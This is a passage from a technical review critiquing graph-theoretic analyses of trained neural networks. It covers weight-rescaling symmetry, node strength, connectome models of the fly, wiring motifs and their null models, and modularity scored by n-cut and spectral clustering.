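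D = (sum of squared incoming weights) − (sum of squared outgoing weights)

The symmetry explains why the difference between the two sums of squares stays constant. If the incoming weights grow by a tiny fraction and the outgoing weights shrink by the same fraction, the network's error stays the same, so the two changes must have equal and opposite effects on the error. Gradient flow moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so it changes both sums of squares at the same rate.

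In the example, D is 5 − 9 = −4 for the original weights and 500 − 0.09 = 499.91 for the rescaled ones. Gradient flow would preserve both values, so it would never turn one version of the neuron into the other. Training this way keeps whatever imbalance the starting weights have, and the result looks balanced only if that imbalance is small compared with the trained weights.

Du and colleagues checked this on a ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs. When the three weight matrices started with equal sums of squares, the sums after 10,000 steps were 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68. In a second run, all weights started with the same variance. The first matrix has ten times as many entries as the second, so its sum of squares started at about 10, compared with 1 for the second. The sums after training were 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The gap of about 9 between the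 first two sums hardly changed, but both grew so much that their ratio fell from about 10 to 1.2.

Whether this helps a graph study depends on its networks' starting weights. Scabini and Bruno's large starting weights have an average square of 0.27. A neuron in their first hidden layer has 784 incoming and 100 outgoing weights, so the squares of its incoming weights initially sum to about 212 and those of its outgoing weights to about 27. Gradient flow would preserve this difference of about 185, so much of a neuron's strength in such a network can come from the scale of the starting weights.

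Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, does remove imbalances. If it pulls each weight w with force λw, then under gradient flow the difference shrinks exponentially:

D(t) = D(0) × exp(−2λt)

Here t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the gap halves about every 6,900 steps, or roughly 12 passes over MNIST in batches of 100 images. Short training runs therefore leave much of the imbalance in place. The theorem covers only plain gradient descent. Adaptive methods, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, now dominate practice, but Du and colleagues left them to future work.

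A researcher can also fix the scale by hand before measuring. Rescaling the example neuron by a factor of about 1.16 makes its incoming and outgoing sums of squares equal and gives a strength of 6.06. An equally reasonable choice, setting the incoming sum of squares to 1, gives 8.05. Either convention gives the same measurements for all rescaled copies of a network, but the values, and sometimes the ranking of the neurons, depend on the convention. A simple check is to rescale all hidden neurons by random factors and repeat the analysis. Any conclusion that changes depends partly on scale.

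### Connections that never carry a signal

Even after the scale is fixed, the weight graph does not include the data. Each edge sends the next neuron its weight multiplied by the activation of the neuron it comes from, so the weight has no effect if that activation is always zero. In the small invented network from earlier, h₂ has an outgoing weight of 2 but an activation of zero on all four input pairs, so raising the weight to 2,000 would not change any of the four outputs.

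Such edges also keep traces of their random starting weights. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the sending neuron's activation, so if that neuron is always silent, only weight decay can change the weight. The corner pixels of MNIST images are almost always black, so their weights stay close to their starting values. Node strength counts these weights the same way as weights shaped by training.

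Large weights can have no effect on a neuron's output. If a neuron's two inputs always have the same value, and their weights are 5 and −5, their contributions cancel every time. The neuron has a high absolute strength, but its output depends only on its bias. Whether the inputs are always equal depends on the data, so the weights alone don't show it. The path products that rescaling leaves unchanged have a similar problem, because a path transmits a signal only when every ReLU neuron along it is active, and different inputs activate different neurons.

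A network's weights, biases and activation function together determine its output for every possible input. But the weights don't show which inputs occur in practice, and many graph studies leave out the biases and the activation function. If h₂ had a bias of 0 instead of −2, it would be active on three of the four input pairs, but the weight graph would look the same.

### Adding data to node strength

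La Malfa and colleagues raised the objection about inputs against their own earlier measures. Their 2024 paper returns to the two data-based measures from 2022: the pre-activation, which they call Neurons Strength, and the activation. They define both for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks and for autoencoders, and compare them with node strength.

They trained a pool of 30 networks for each setting and computed the new measures on 100 samples per network. They compared the four architectures, then three activation functions (none, ReLU and sigmoid), and then networks of different depths. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result:

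| Architecture | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, accuracy | 0.90–0.95 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Convolutional, accuracy | 0.89–0.96 | 0.54–0.60 |
| Recurrent, accuracy | 0.84–0.89 | 0.43–0.45 |
| Autoencoder, mean squared error | 0.058–0.067 | 0.83–0.93 |

These are modest results for 2024. Good convolutional networks had long classified well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the patterns in the CIFAR-10 networks come from networks that had only partly learned the task. The starting weights had a variance of 0.05 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Before any training, a neuron that reads a whole image would therefore have an incoming strength with a standard deviation of about 6 for MNIST and 39 for CIFAR-10 in colour. Differences in node strength between the two tasks may result from this difference in starting variance.

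The data-based measures capture information that node strength misses. In recurrent networks, the distribution of pre-activations had a much sharper peak and heavier tails than the distribution of incoming strength. La Malfa and colleagues attribute this difference to the data, since it didn't appear in the weights alone.

#### Heatmaps of recurrent networks

The result closest to an interpretation comes from 30 recurrent networks that process an image piece by piece. La Malfa and colleagues mapped the networks' pre-activations back onto the image as a heatmap. In trained networks, one region of the image excited the neurons most, while untrained networks had no such region. The researchers conclude that training tunes the networks to patterns in the central part of the image.

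The untrained networks are a weaker comparison than they seem. Their weights are random and average zero, so positive and negative pre-activations tend to cancel. If the heatmap averages signed values over many neurons and networks, it will be flat for untrained networks whatever the images look like. A recurrent network also receives different parts of the image at different times, so a bright region could reflect how the hidden state builds up over the sequence. Training the networks on digits shifted to one side would test the conclusion, because the bright region should move with the digits if the conclusion is right.

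In the published version of the paper, La Malfa and colleagues add a comparison with layer-wise relevance propagation, a standard method that works backwards from the network's answer to give each pixel a share of the responsibility. On MNIST, relevance propagation usually marked the digit itself, while the new measure marked the upper part of the image. They leave this disagreement to future work. The result also fits poorly with their conclusion about the central part of the image. Blanking out each region in turn and comparing the loss of accuracy could settle which map is more faithful.

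#### Does node strength predict activity?

La Malfa and colleagues repeat their finding that node strength does not correlate with the data-based measures in either deep or shallow networks. They base this on scatter plots and give no correlation coefficient in the text, captions or table.

A coefficient would matter here, because the expected value is not always zero. Suppose the incoming weights of a layer's neurons are independent random draws with mean 0, as they are before training, and the biases are 0. If the layer receives the values aᵢ, the correlation across its neurons between incoming strength and pre-activation is then:

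r = (average of the aᵢ) / √(average of the aᵢ²)

The value of r is 1 for an all-white image, about 0.45 (0.2 / √0.2) for an image with a fifth of its pixels white and the rest black, and 0 for an image whose pixel values have been shifted to average zero. The missing correlation could therefore come partly from how the images were prepared. The autoencoders' errors of 0.83 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10 would be implausibly large for pixel values between 0 and 1, which suggests that the values were on another scale, possibly one centred on zero. Separate coefficients for each layer, before and after training, would show how much of the result comes from learning.

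If the finding holds, it undermines the claim, which the same paper repeats from earlier work, that a neuron with unusually high node strength transmits a stronger signal than others. It also affects the paper's use of "dead units" for an abundance of weights that are negative or close to zero. A dead neuron commonly means one that never activates, and finding one usually takes data. The weights and bias are enough only in special cases, such as when all inputs are non-negative and the incoming weights and the bias are all negative.

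#### How much graph theory is left

Neurons Strength is the pre-activation, so every network computes it for every neuron each time it runs, and researchers routinely record it without drawing a weight graph. It involves no paths, centralities, communities or null models. The repair has largely replaced the graph with ordinary recordings of activity. What remains of the original approach is the practice, taken from physics, of studying distributions over many neurons and many networks, which can be useful.

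A graph measure could also use data. One could label each edge with the average share of the receiving neuron's input that it delivers, then look for central neurons or communities. The shares would be computed from the absolute value of the weight times the sending neuron's activation. They also don't change under rescaling, because if the sending neuron's activation grows by a factor, its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor, and a factor on the receiving neuron multiplies all its inputs equally. Relevance propagation uses similar shares to pass responsibility back through the layers. Correlation graphs, which later work built for language models, don't use the weights at all. Even a good measure of activity may not isolate one role per neuron, since a neuron can take part in several features at once (superposition).

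Leaving out the inputs matters more in transformers, because their attention mechanism calculates, for each text, how strongly every position draws on every other position. Some of the connections therefore change with the input, and a fixed weight graph cannot contain them. La Malfa and colleagues sketch a way to treat the calculations inside attention as operations between nodes, but leave the details and experiments to later work.

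### A microprocessor with a complete wiring diagram

Neuroscientists have long argued about how much a connectome, a complete map of the connections in a nervous system, can reveal about what the system does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried their field's methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used this chip, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical one. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and worked out how all its 3,510 transistors connect. The simulation built from this work was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

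Other researchers had already run a clustering algorithm on the wiring of part of the chip, and it sorted the transistors into several types. One type contained transistors that hold a stored value from one clock tick to the next, two others mostly contained inverters, and another controlled access to three of the chip's registers, its small internal memories. These groups have some meaning, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups mix local and global features of the wiring. Jonas and Kording found that the result left them far from explaining how the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to the circuits that add them.

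The chip also illustrates the objection about inputs, because the same transistors run all three games and only the program in memory differs. No analysis of the wiring could show which game is running, or that the chip plays games at all.

Jonas and Kording's results suggest that ablation, which seems the obvious alternative to analyzing weights, can also mislead. Removing a single transistor had no effect on any of the three games in 1,565 cases and stopped all three in 1,560. The other 385 transistors affected some games but not others. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call any of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need and another doesn't. They suggest that ablation would have been more informative if the chip had performed a single operation over and over.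 Similarly, if removing a neuron from a neural network lowers its accuracy on a task, the neuron matters for that task, but finding out what it computes takes tests that isolate particular parts of the task.

The simulation and the experiment both required the chip's wiring diagram. But the diagram was useful because it allowed researchers to run the chip, which is different from computing statistics of the graph. The two uses can even suggest opposite conclusions. Graph analyses of the fly's brain find short paths between almost any two neurons, which could suggest very effective communication across the whole brain. However, *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes a model of the brain's dynamics in which small, independent groups of neurons account for most of the activity, and stimulating one group has little effect on neurons outside it. Experiments that stimulate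 real neurons will have to show which picture is right.

### What a connectome leaves open

A biological wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how excitable each neuron is or how quickly it responds. An artificial network's weights don't have these gaps. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of how much the gaps matter. The corresponding paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, uses an artificial "teacher" network to represent the real nervous system. A "student" network with the same connections but different neuron properties learns to reproduce the teacher's activity. Knowing the connections and the task was often not enough to determine the activity. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity, and the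 theory can help researchers choose which neurons to record.

The comparison holds only partly for artificial networks. Their biases and activation functions correspond roughly to the unknown properties of biological neurons, so a researcher who leaves them out of the weight graph faces the same problem as the biologist. But both are available to anyone who has the network's parameters, as are the activations of every neuron.

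The best evidence for wiring diagrams comes from the fly's visual system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network of 45,669 neurons in 64 cell types, with about 1.5 million connections copied from the fly's motion pathways. Because cells of the same type shared their properties, only 734 parameters were unknown. They trained these parameters to make the network detect motion in video, without using recordings from real neurons, and repeated the training to obtain 50 versions. They compared the ten best versions with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The typical response across these versions correctly predicted whether cells respond more to light or to dark for all 32 cell types with known preferences. The models also identified the cells known to detect motion.

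The models needed both the wiring and the task to predict activity well. With the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, they still predicted the preference for light or dark well, but predicted the direction of motion poorly. With the task but only a coarse map of which cell types connect, they predicted activity poorly in general. Even the wiring and task together did not fully determine the tuning of a cell type called T4c, which responds to upward motion in real flies. It was upward-tuned in one group of models, downward-tuned in another and had no preference in a third. The groups' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group performed only slightly better than the others. Selecting the models that matched the real tuning of T4c also selected models that were right about two of the cell types feeding it, as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's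 theory would predict.

Lappalainen and colleagues also examined when such predictions succeed, using artificial networks trained on MNIST. For each level of connectivity, they created 25 networks, then trained copies that shared only the wiring on the same task. The activity of matching neurons had a median correlation of 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 at 80%. If the copies also had noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every level. In a fully connected network, the information therefore lies in the weights, since knowing which neurons connect reveals almost nothing. But even with the estimated strengths, the predictions came from running the copies on images of digits, so this success doesn't carry over to statistics of the weights alone.

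More recently, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, combined data on wiring, properties of individual cell types and recorded activity to build a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. Although they trained it only on responses to brief moving stripes, it also reproduced responses to natural scenes.

Sometimes a researcher can infer a function directly from the wiring. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) traced specific connections in the fly's optic lobe and predicted that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes, and that several of them respond to the orientation of what the fly sees. This method requires knowing what the inputs represent, and Seung offered the results as predictions for experiments to test.

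In the motion models, a cell's local wiring did not reliably show what it computes. To detect the direction of motion, a cell needs asymmetrically arranged input from several neighbouring points of the visual field. Lappalainen and colleagues found 19 cell types with this wiring pattern, but their models predicted that only 12 of them respond selectively to motion. The distance between a cell's excitatory and inhibitory inputs was not a good predictor of its selectivity either.

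## Recurring wiring patterns and the choice of random comparison

Network scientists call a small wiring pattern a motif if it occurs more often in a graph than a null model predicts. Biologists have found motifs in gene regulation, food webs and nervous systems. Some have an obvious meaning, such as the three-node chain in a food web, where a predator eats an animal that eats something else. If trained neural networks also had motifs, researchers could try to explain a network in terms of a few building blocks instead of thousands of weights.

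### How to count motifs

A fully connected network contains every pattern that its layers permit, so counting only makes sense after removing weak connections. The researcher picks a threshold and deletes every edge whose absolute weight lies below it. A program then lists all small groups of connected nodes, usually three to six at a time, and counts how often each pattern occurs. In a plain layered graph, three connected nodes can form only three patterns: two neurons feeding one (converging), one neuron feeding two (diverging), and a chain across three layers. The program repeats the count on many randomised graphs and computes a z-score:

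Z = (N_real − average of N_random) / (standard deviation of N_random)

Here N_real is the count in the real network and N_random is the count in a randomised one. Suppose four inputs can connect to two neurons, and the threshold leaves four of the eight possible edges, all leading to the first neuron. Any two of these edges form a converging pattern, so there are six such patterns. If the null model places four edges at random among the eight positions, the average count is 2.57 and the standard deviation is 0.77, which gives a z-score of about 4.5. A stricter null model also keeps each node's degree, meaning its number of edges. Every random graph then has four edges on the first neuron and six converging patterns, like the real one, so the high z-score only reflected one neuron having more edges than the other.

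The threshold also makes the result depend on the scale of the weights. Rescaling a ReLU neuron can move its incoming edges above the threshold and its outgoing edges below it without changing the network's function.

### Motifs before and after training

Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, searched for motifs of four and six nodes in a ReLU network with 31 inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, and four outputs. The network learned two tasks, each of which involved sorting artificial data into four classes. In the first, the 31 input values formed a binary tree, in which values passed from parent to child with some randomness. In the second, they formed four independent groups, and each example activated one group. All examples of a class were identical in this task, so the network only had to tell four input patterns apart.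 Training accuracy reached 100% within a few passes over the data, depending on the starting weights.

Zambra and colleagues compared three ways of drawing the starting weights: from a normal distribution with a small spread, with the Glorot method, and as orthogonal matrices, which are meant to keep deep networks learning quickly. After training, the same two four-node patterns stood out in every case. One was the diamond, in which a neuron feeds two others that both feed a fourth. The other was the bi-parallel pattern. Both are also common in the protein networks that carry signals inside cells, and Zambra and colleagues suggest that neural networks and these protein networks may process information in similar ways.

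The diamond and the bi-parallel pattern were already the most significant patterns before training, when learning could not have produced them. They stood out clearly with Glorot and orthogonal weights and less so with normal weights. An untrained network with independent random weights is itself a random layered graph, so its z-scores should be close to zero if the null model keeps the layers.

One possible explanation is that the randomised copies were less layered than the original. The usual way to randomise a graph while keeping all degrees is to swap the targets of two edges, replacing a→b and c→d with a→d and c→b. If the two edges come from neighbouring pairs of layers, the swap creates one edge that skips a layer and one between neurons in the same layer. Diamonds could then be more common in the real network just because it has layers. Zambra and colleagues suggest that the layered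 design alone may produce some of the motifs. They propose starting a network with the rarest patterns and checking whether training replaces them with the usual ones.

The six-node patterns differed between tasks and between starting weights. Zambra and colleagues could not tell whether the differences came from the data or from random variation in training. They also chose several settings, including the threshold, by rule of thumb. The starting weights clearly influenced which patterns stood out, so the results support a weaker conclusion than the one in the abstract, which attributes the final wiring mainly to learning.

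Networks initialized with orthogonal weights learned fastest, and those initialized with normally distributed weights learned slowest. Zambra and colleagues suggest that motifs already present at initialization speed up learning. But the Glorot and orthogonal methods also produced larger weights, which can speed up learning on their own and leave more edges above a fixed threshold.

### Motifs in pruned networks

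Pruning avoids an arbitrary threshold, because the remaining connections still have to do the task. In *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2024) trained 350 networks to control a simulated hawkmoth. Each network used the moth's initial state and desired final state to calculate the force of the wings, the direction of that force and the twisting force on the abdomen. The researchers repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained the networks. At the highest level of pruning, 98%, about 6,600 of roughly 330,000 weights remained.

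Zahn and colleagues compared each network with 1,000 random graphs that had the same number of neurons and connections in every layer. At 98% pruning, the average z-score of every pattern was well above 10 or well below −10. Chains of three or four neurons were rarer than in the random graphs, and all other patterns were more common. These results were consistent across the 350 networks despite their different starting weights. Zahn and colleagues suggest that the distribution of these patterns may encode a network's function, but they leave that link for future experiments.

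The numbers of incoming and outgoing edges at each neuron, called its degrees, can explain the three-node results. A neuron with n incoming edges is the target of n(n − 1)/2 converging patterns, and the same formula gives the diverging patterns for outgoing edges. A neuron with p incoming and q outgoing edges is the middle of p × q chains. The degrees therefore determine all three counts, so a null model that preserved them would give the same counts as the real network. With the null model of Zahn and colleagues, a surplus of converging and diverging patterns means that some neurons kept many more connections than others. A shortage of chains means that neurons with many incoming connections tended to have few outgoing ones.

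Pruning weights by size creates uneven degrees whenever some neurons have larger weights than others, so these motif counts are closely related to node strength. Only larger patterns can add information beyond the degrees. One example is the bi-fan, in which two neurons both feed the same two targets. Uneven degrees also make bi-fans more common, so they need a stricter null model too.

All 350 networks learned the same task, so their agreement doesn't show that the motifs are specific to moth flight. Pruning may produce similar patterns in networks trained to do something else. Training a second group on a different task, with the same layers and the same amount of pruning, would test this.

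### Signed patterns in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks can contain many more patterns, because their connections can form loops. Without self-connections, there are 16 ways to wire three nodes, including those that leave some nodes unconnected. *Analysis of Structure and Dynamics in Three-Neuron Motifs* (Krauss, Zankl and colleagues, 2019) also allows self-connections and distinguishes positive from negative connections, which gives 3,411 patterns. Without the signs there would be 104. If all 3,411 were tested and their z-scores were normally distributed, around 150 would lie above 2 or below −2 by chance.

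In very small recurrent networks, researchers have linked such patterns to what the networks can compute. *Identifying structural design principles* (2026) used a second neural network to predict the performance of recurrent networks from structural features, such as their three-node patterns. A few local features largely determined computational ability, and short loops were especially important. Some networks with few connections outperformed denser ones. Some of the networks studied had only four neurons, so a three-node pattern covered most of their wiring. In a network of thousands of neurons, the same pattern can appear in many places with different inputs.

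Zhang, Moore, Yan and Li (2023) studied larger structures of this kind in *Universal structural patterns in sparse recurrent neural networks* (Communications Physics). *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding as universal patterns of signed motifs. If the same patterns appear whatever the task, they may reveal something about training or sparse wiring in general, but they can't explain how one network differs from another.

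Research on social networks shows that signs also make it harder to choose a null model. In the theory of strong balance, a triangle of friendships and hostilities is balanced if it has an even number of negative edges, as when two friends share an enemy. Hao and Kovács (2024), in *Proper network randomization is key to assessing social balance*, built a balanced artificial network of 120,000 nodes and tested whether four null models could detect the balance. The first swapped edges without regard to their signs, and the second kept all edges in place but shuffled their signs. Both wrongly indicated that triangles with two negative edges, which are balanced, were too rare. The third rewired positive and negative edges separately. It gave the right answer for triangles but failed for some four-node patterns. The fourth kept every edge in place and preserved, on average, each node's numbers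 of positive and negative edges. It was the only one to detect balance in both the triangles and the four-node patterns.

The first two null models failed partly because nodes differed in their share of positive edges. Neurons differ in this way too. In the digit network of Testolin and colleagues, most neurons had negative strength, while a few had strongly positive strength. Shuffling signs across a whole recurrent network would erase this difference, and a pattern could then look significant only because some neurons are mostly inhibitory.

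### A biological wiring advantage that disappeared

The choice of null model can also reverse the conclusion of an experiment on performance. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) used the fly motion model of Lappalainen and colleagues to test whether biological wiring helps a network learn to identify the direction of a moving edge. The comparison network had the same number of neurons, connections and self-connections, but its other connections were random.

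After five training steps, the network with the fly's wiring had a loss (a measure of error) of 0.514, compared with 0.698 for the random one. Its average activity was also lower, at 0.656 compared with 1.861. But both networks started with parameters saved from training the fly's wiring, so the random network's parameters had been fitted to different connections. Its neurons also had different degrees (numbers of connections), so a neuron that receives many connections in the fly could receive few in the random graph.

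Dhiman then removed both problems, first by starting both networks from the same random parameters and then by using a random graph that kept every neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. The differences below are the random network's value minus the biological network's, so a positive number means the random network had a higher loss or more activity.

| Starting parameters | Random graph | Steps | Difference in loss | Difference in activity |
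|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the fly's wiring | Degrees not kept | 5 | 0.1841 | 1.2056 |
| Trained on the fly's wiring | Degrees not kept | 10 | 0.0583 | 0.6397 |
| Random | Degrees not kept | 5 | −0.0020 | 0.0323 |
| Random | Degrees not kept | 10 | −0.0020 | 0.0202 |
| Random | Degrees kept | 5 | 0.0003 | −0.0106 |
| Random | Degrees kept | 10 | −0.0018 | −0.0087 |

When both networks started from random parameters, the advantage in loss disappeared, and so did most of the difference in activity. When the random wiring also preserved the neurons' degrees, the remaining difference in activity reversed slightly. Five rewired graphs, each with three random seeds, gave similar results, with an average loss of 0.5155 for the fly's wiring and 0.5172 for the random wiring. The network with the fly's wiring still ran faster, in about 123 seconds instead of 133. Dhiman doesn't count this as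 a benefit of the wiring, because running time also depends on how the computer stores the connections.

The stricter random graphs kept at least two thirds of the fly's roughly 1.5 million connections, because Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in each and a swap changes two edges. This similarity weakens the evidence about activity. It matters less for the loss, because the difference in loss had already disappeared with the fully random graph, which shares hardly any connections with the fly.

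A more serious limitation is that the networks had barely started to learn. The correct outputs are six directions spread evenly around a circle, each given as two coordinates. If the loss is the average squared error per coordinate, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5, almost the same as that of the networks that started from random parameters. Dhiman's controls therefore remove the evidence for an early advantage, but they don't show that the fly's wiring makes no difference after full training.

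In this experiment, Dhiman fixed the wiring before training, whereas Zambra and colleagues and Zahn and colleagues looked for structure that training or pruning had produced. Studies of network design also fix the wiring in advance. In *Graph Structure of Neural Networks*, You, Leskovec, He and Xie (2020) generated graphs, turned them into networks and related the graphs' clustering and path lengths to accuracy after training. *Optimal Recurrent Network Topologies for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) describes this as small-world structure observed in trained networks, although You and colleagues had chosen the graphs beforehand. Arya and Lee (2026), in *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance of neural networks*, extended the method to graphs with communities. Their best five-layer network made about 5% fewer errors on CIFAR-10 than a fully connected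 one, whose error rate was 33.28%. All the eight-layer sparse networks they tested did worse when compared with that same 33.28%, so greater depth may itself explain part of the reversal. Such experiments can show whether wiring affects learning, but not what a trained network computes.

### Randomising a trained network to test its function

Randomised copies of a network usually serve only as a comparison for a graph measure. Running them on the task also takes the inputs into account and shows directly which properties of the weights the network needs. Jankowski and colleagues did this with networks that had a single hidden layer of 64 ReLU neurons and distinguished between two classes of image. They used visual similarity to choose an easy and a hard pair of classes, such as 0 and 7 (easy) and 7 and 9 (hard) for MNIST. They trained 100 networks for each pair and didn't retrain them after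 changing the weights.

Removing the smallest weights reduced accuracy much faster on the hard task than on the easy one. The difference was larger when Jankowski and colleagues replaced every positive weight with 1 and every negative weight with −1. Networks for the easy task remained fairly accurate, while those for the hard task fell to nearly 50%, the accuracy of guessing. But removing enough of the smallest weights first made the hard-task networks much more accurate. At some levels of pruning, they outperformed networks that had kept the original values of their remaining weights.

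Reducing weights to signs gives a weight of 0.001 the same influence as one of 0.5, so thousands of almost irrelevant weights can together outweigh the important ones. Pruning the network first removes these small weights. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the weights before taking their signs also improved the sign-only networks, as did flipping the signs of some of the smallest weights. If the small weights only added random noise, flipping their signs should make no difference on average. The improvement suggests that they jointly push the output in one direction, and that flipping some of them cancels this push.

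A joint push would also affect how we should interpret the 50% accuracy. A network that assigns every image to the same class scores 50% even if its output still differs between sevens and nines. Adjusting the cutoff between the two classes after changing the weights would show how much information the network had lost.

Jankowski and colleagues also shuffled or rewired the weights in seven ways, each of which preserved different properties. The results for the easy tasks fall into two clear groups:

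| What they shuffled | What stayed the same | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights in a layer | The collection of weights | Chance |
| The outgoing weights of each neuron | Its outgoing strength | Chance |
| The incoming weights of each neuron | Its incoming strength | Chance |
| The ends of positive connections | Each neuron's number of positive and negative connections | Chance |
| Positive and negative weights separately | The sign of every connection | High |
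| The same, within each neuron's outgoing weights | All signs and outgoing strengths | High |
| The same, within each neuron's incoming weights | All signs and incoming strengths | High |

Shuffling each neuron's incoming weights doesn't change its incoming strength, yet the network can no longer do the task. This is strong evidence against using node strength to explain what a network does. Preserving how many positive and negative connections each neuron has doesn't help either. On the easy tasks, performance depends mainly on which inputs each neuron adds and which it subtracts. Adding up a neuron's weights discards this information because it belongs to specific connections, such as the one from a pixel in the middle of the image.

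On harder tasks, the sizes of the weights matter too. Jankowski and colleagues repeated the test for pairs of MNIST digits, all of which the original networks distinguished with over 98% accuracy. Shuffling positive and negative weights separately hardly affected accuracy for some pairs but lowered it by almost 50 percentage points for 7 and 9. Pairs that lost more accuracy from shuffling also tended to lose more when weights were reduced to their signs, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Jankowski and colleagues propose using either loss to measure a task's complexity. The correlation is not independent confirmation, though, because both changes keep the signs and discard which connection had which size of weight. The spread of the weights was not a reliable alternative, because it was smaller for the easy task on MNIST but larger for the easy task on Fashion MNIST.

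Jankowski and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a language model with about 65 million parameters, on finding names in text, changing one layer at a time. Reducing weights to their signs hurt performance in early layers, but later layers kept working well even when many connections were also removed. DistilBERT still performed reasonably well after all the weights in a layer were shuffled and some of its connections were removed, whereas shuffling had reduced the small image networks to guessing. They attribute this to skip connections, which bypass the altered layer. A later layer may therefore seem robust because the signs of its weights are enough, or because the task hardly needs the layer. Ablating the whole layer would distinguish between these explanations. If performance barely changes, the success of the sign-only version is little evidence of where the layer stores its information.

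## Groups of strongly connected neurons

A motif involves a handful of neurons, while a community, a group with strong connections inside it and weak ones to other groups, can contain hundreds. If a trained network consisted of communities, a researcher could study it one community at a time. In 2021, Filan and colleagues tested whether trained image classifiers have such groups. Their paper replaced an earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which used fewer groups and only fully connected networks. Both versions use the undirected graph of absolute weights.

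### Scoring a division into groups

The normalised cut, or n-cut, scores a division of a graph into k groups X₁ to X_k:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the absolute node strengths of its neurons. A low n-cut means little of the groups' weight crosses between them. Dividing by the volume stops the score from favouring tiny groups. A group of one neuron has no internal edges, so all its weight leaves and it adds 1 to the n-cut, the most any group can add.

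An invented network with six neurons shows how this works. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs, with these absolute weights:

| | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 4 |
| y₁ | 4 | 1 |
| y₂ | 1 | 4 |

Each input and output has a strength of 5, and each hidden neuron has a strength of 10. If x₁, h₁ and y₁ form one group and x₂, h₂ and y₂ form the other, each group has a volume of 20. Four edges of weight 1 cross between them, so the n-cut is 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4. Separating the two outputs from the other four neurons gives a much worse n-cut of 10/10 + 10/30 ≈ 1.33.

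Filan and colleagues also interpret the n-cut probabilistically. If we pick one of the k groups at random, then pick an edge attached to one of its neurons, with heavier edges more likely and edges inside the group counted once for each end, the probability that this edge leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by k. In the example it is 0.4/2, or 20%. For reference, if someone assigned a larger network's neurons at random to 12 equally strong groups, about 11/12 of each group's edge weight would lead out of it, and the n-cut would be about 11.

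### Spectral clustering

The networks in the main experiments have about 1,800 neurons, far too many to try every possible division. Spectral clustering finds a good division, though not necessarily the best one, in four steps:

1. Build the matrix L = I − D⁻¹A, where A contains the edge weights, D has the node strengths on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues.
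3. Give each neuron k coordinates, which are its entries in those eigenvectors.
4. Group the resulting points with k-means.

Multiplying a list of neuron values by D⁻¹A replaces each value with the weighted average of its neighbours' values. If an eigenvector of L has a small eigenvalue λ, this averaging multiplies its entries by 1 − λ, so they barely change. Strongly connected neurons therefore have similar entries, and k-means puts them in the same group.

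In the six-neuron network, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 1, 1, 1.6 and 2. The eigenvector for 0 has the entry 1 for every neuron. The eigenvector for 0.4 has the entry 1 for x₁, h₁ and y₁ and −1 for the other three. With k = 2, the first three neurons are therefore at (1, 1) and the others at (1, −1), and k-means recovers the division with an n-cut of 0.4.

### Absolute and relative clusterability

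Filan and colleagues call a network more clusterable in the absolute sense when its n-cut is lower. But a few large weights among many small ones can produce a low n-cut wherever they are in the network. The researchers therefore also measure relative clusterability, by comparing the trained network's n-cut with those of its 50 shuffled copies. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, the p-value is 1/51, just under 0.02.

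In the six-neuron network, each layer has two weights of 4 and two of 1, which can be arranged in six ways. That gives 36 arrangements for the whole network, and six of them have an n-cut of 0.4, as low as the original's. The original's score is therefore weak evidence of learned structure. In two of these six arrangements, one group contains both inputs and a hidden neuron, and the other contains the second hidden neuron and both outputs. These groups separate early neurons from late ones instead of separating two parallel paths, but the n-cut is the same in both cases.

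### Fully connected networks

The main experiments used MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The networks trained for 20 passes over the data, then for 20 more while pruning removed 90% of the weights. Spectral clustering then divided each network into 12 groups. Before training, the n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4.

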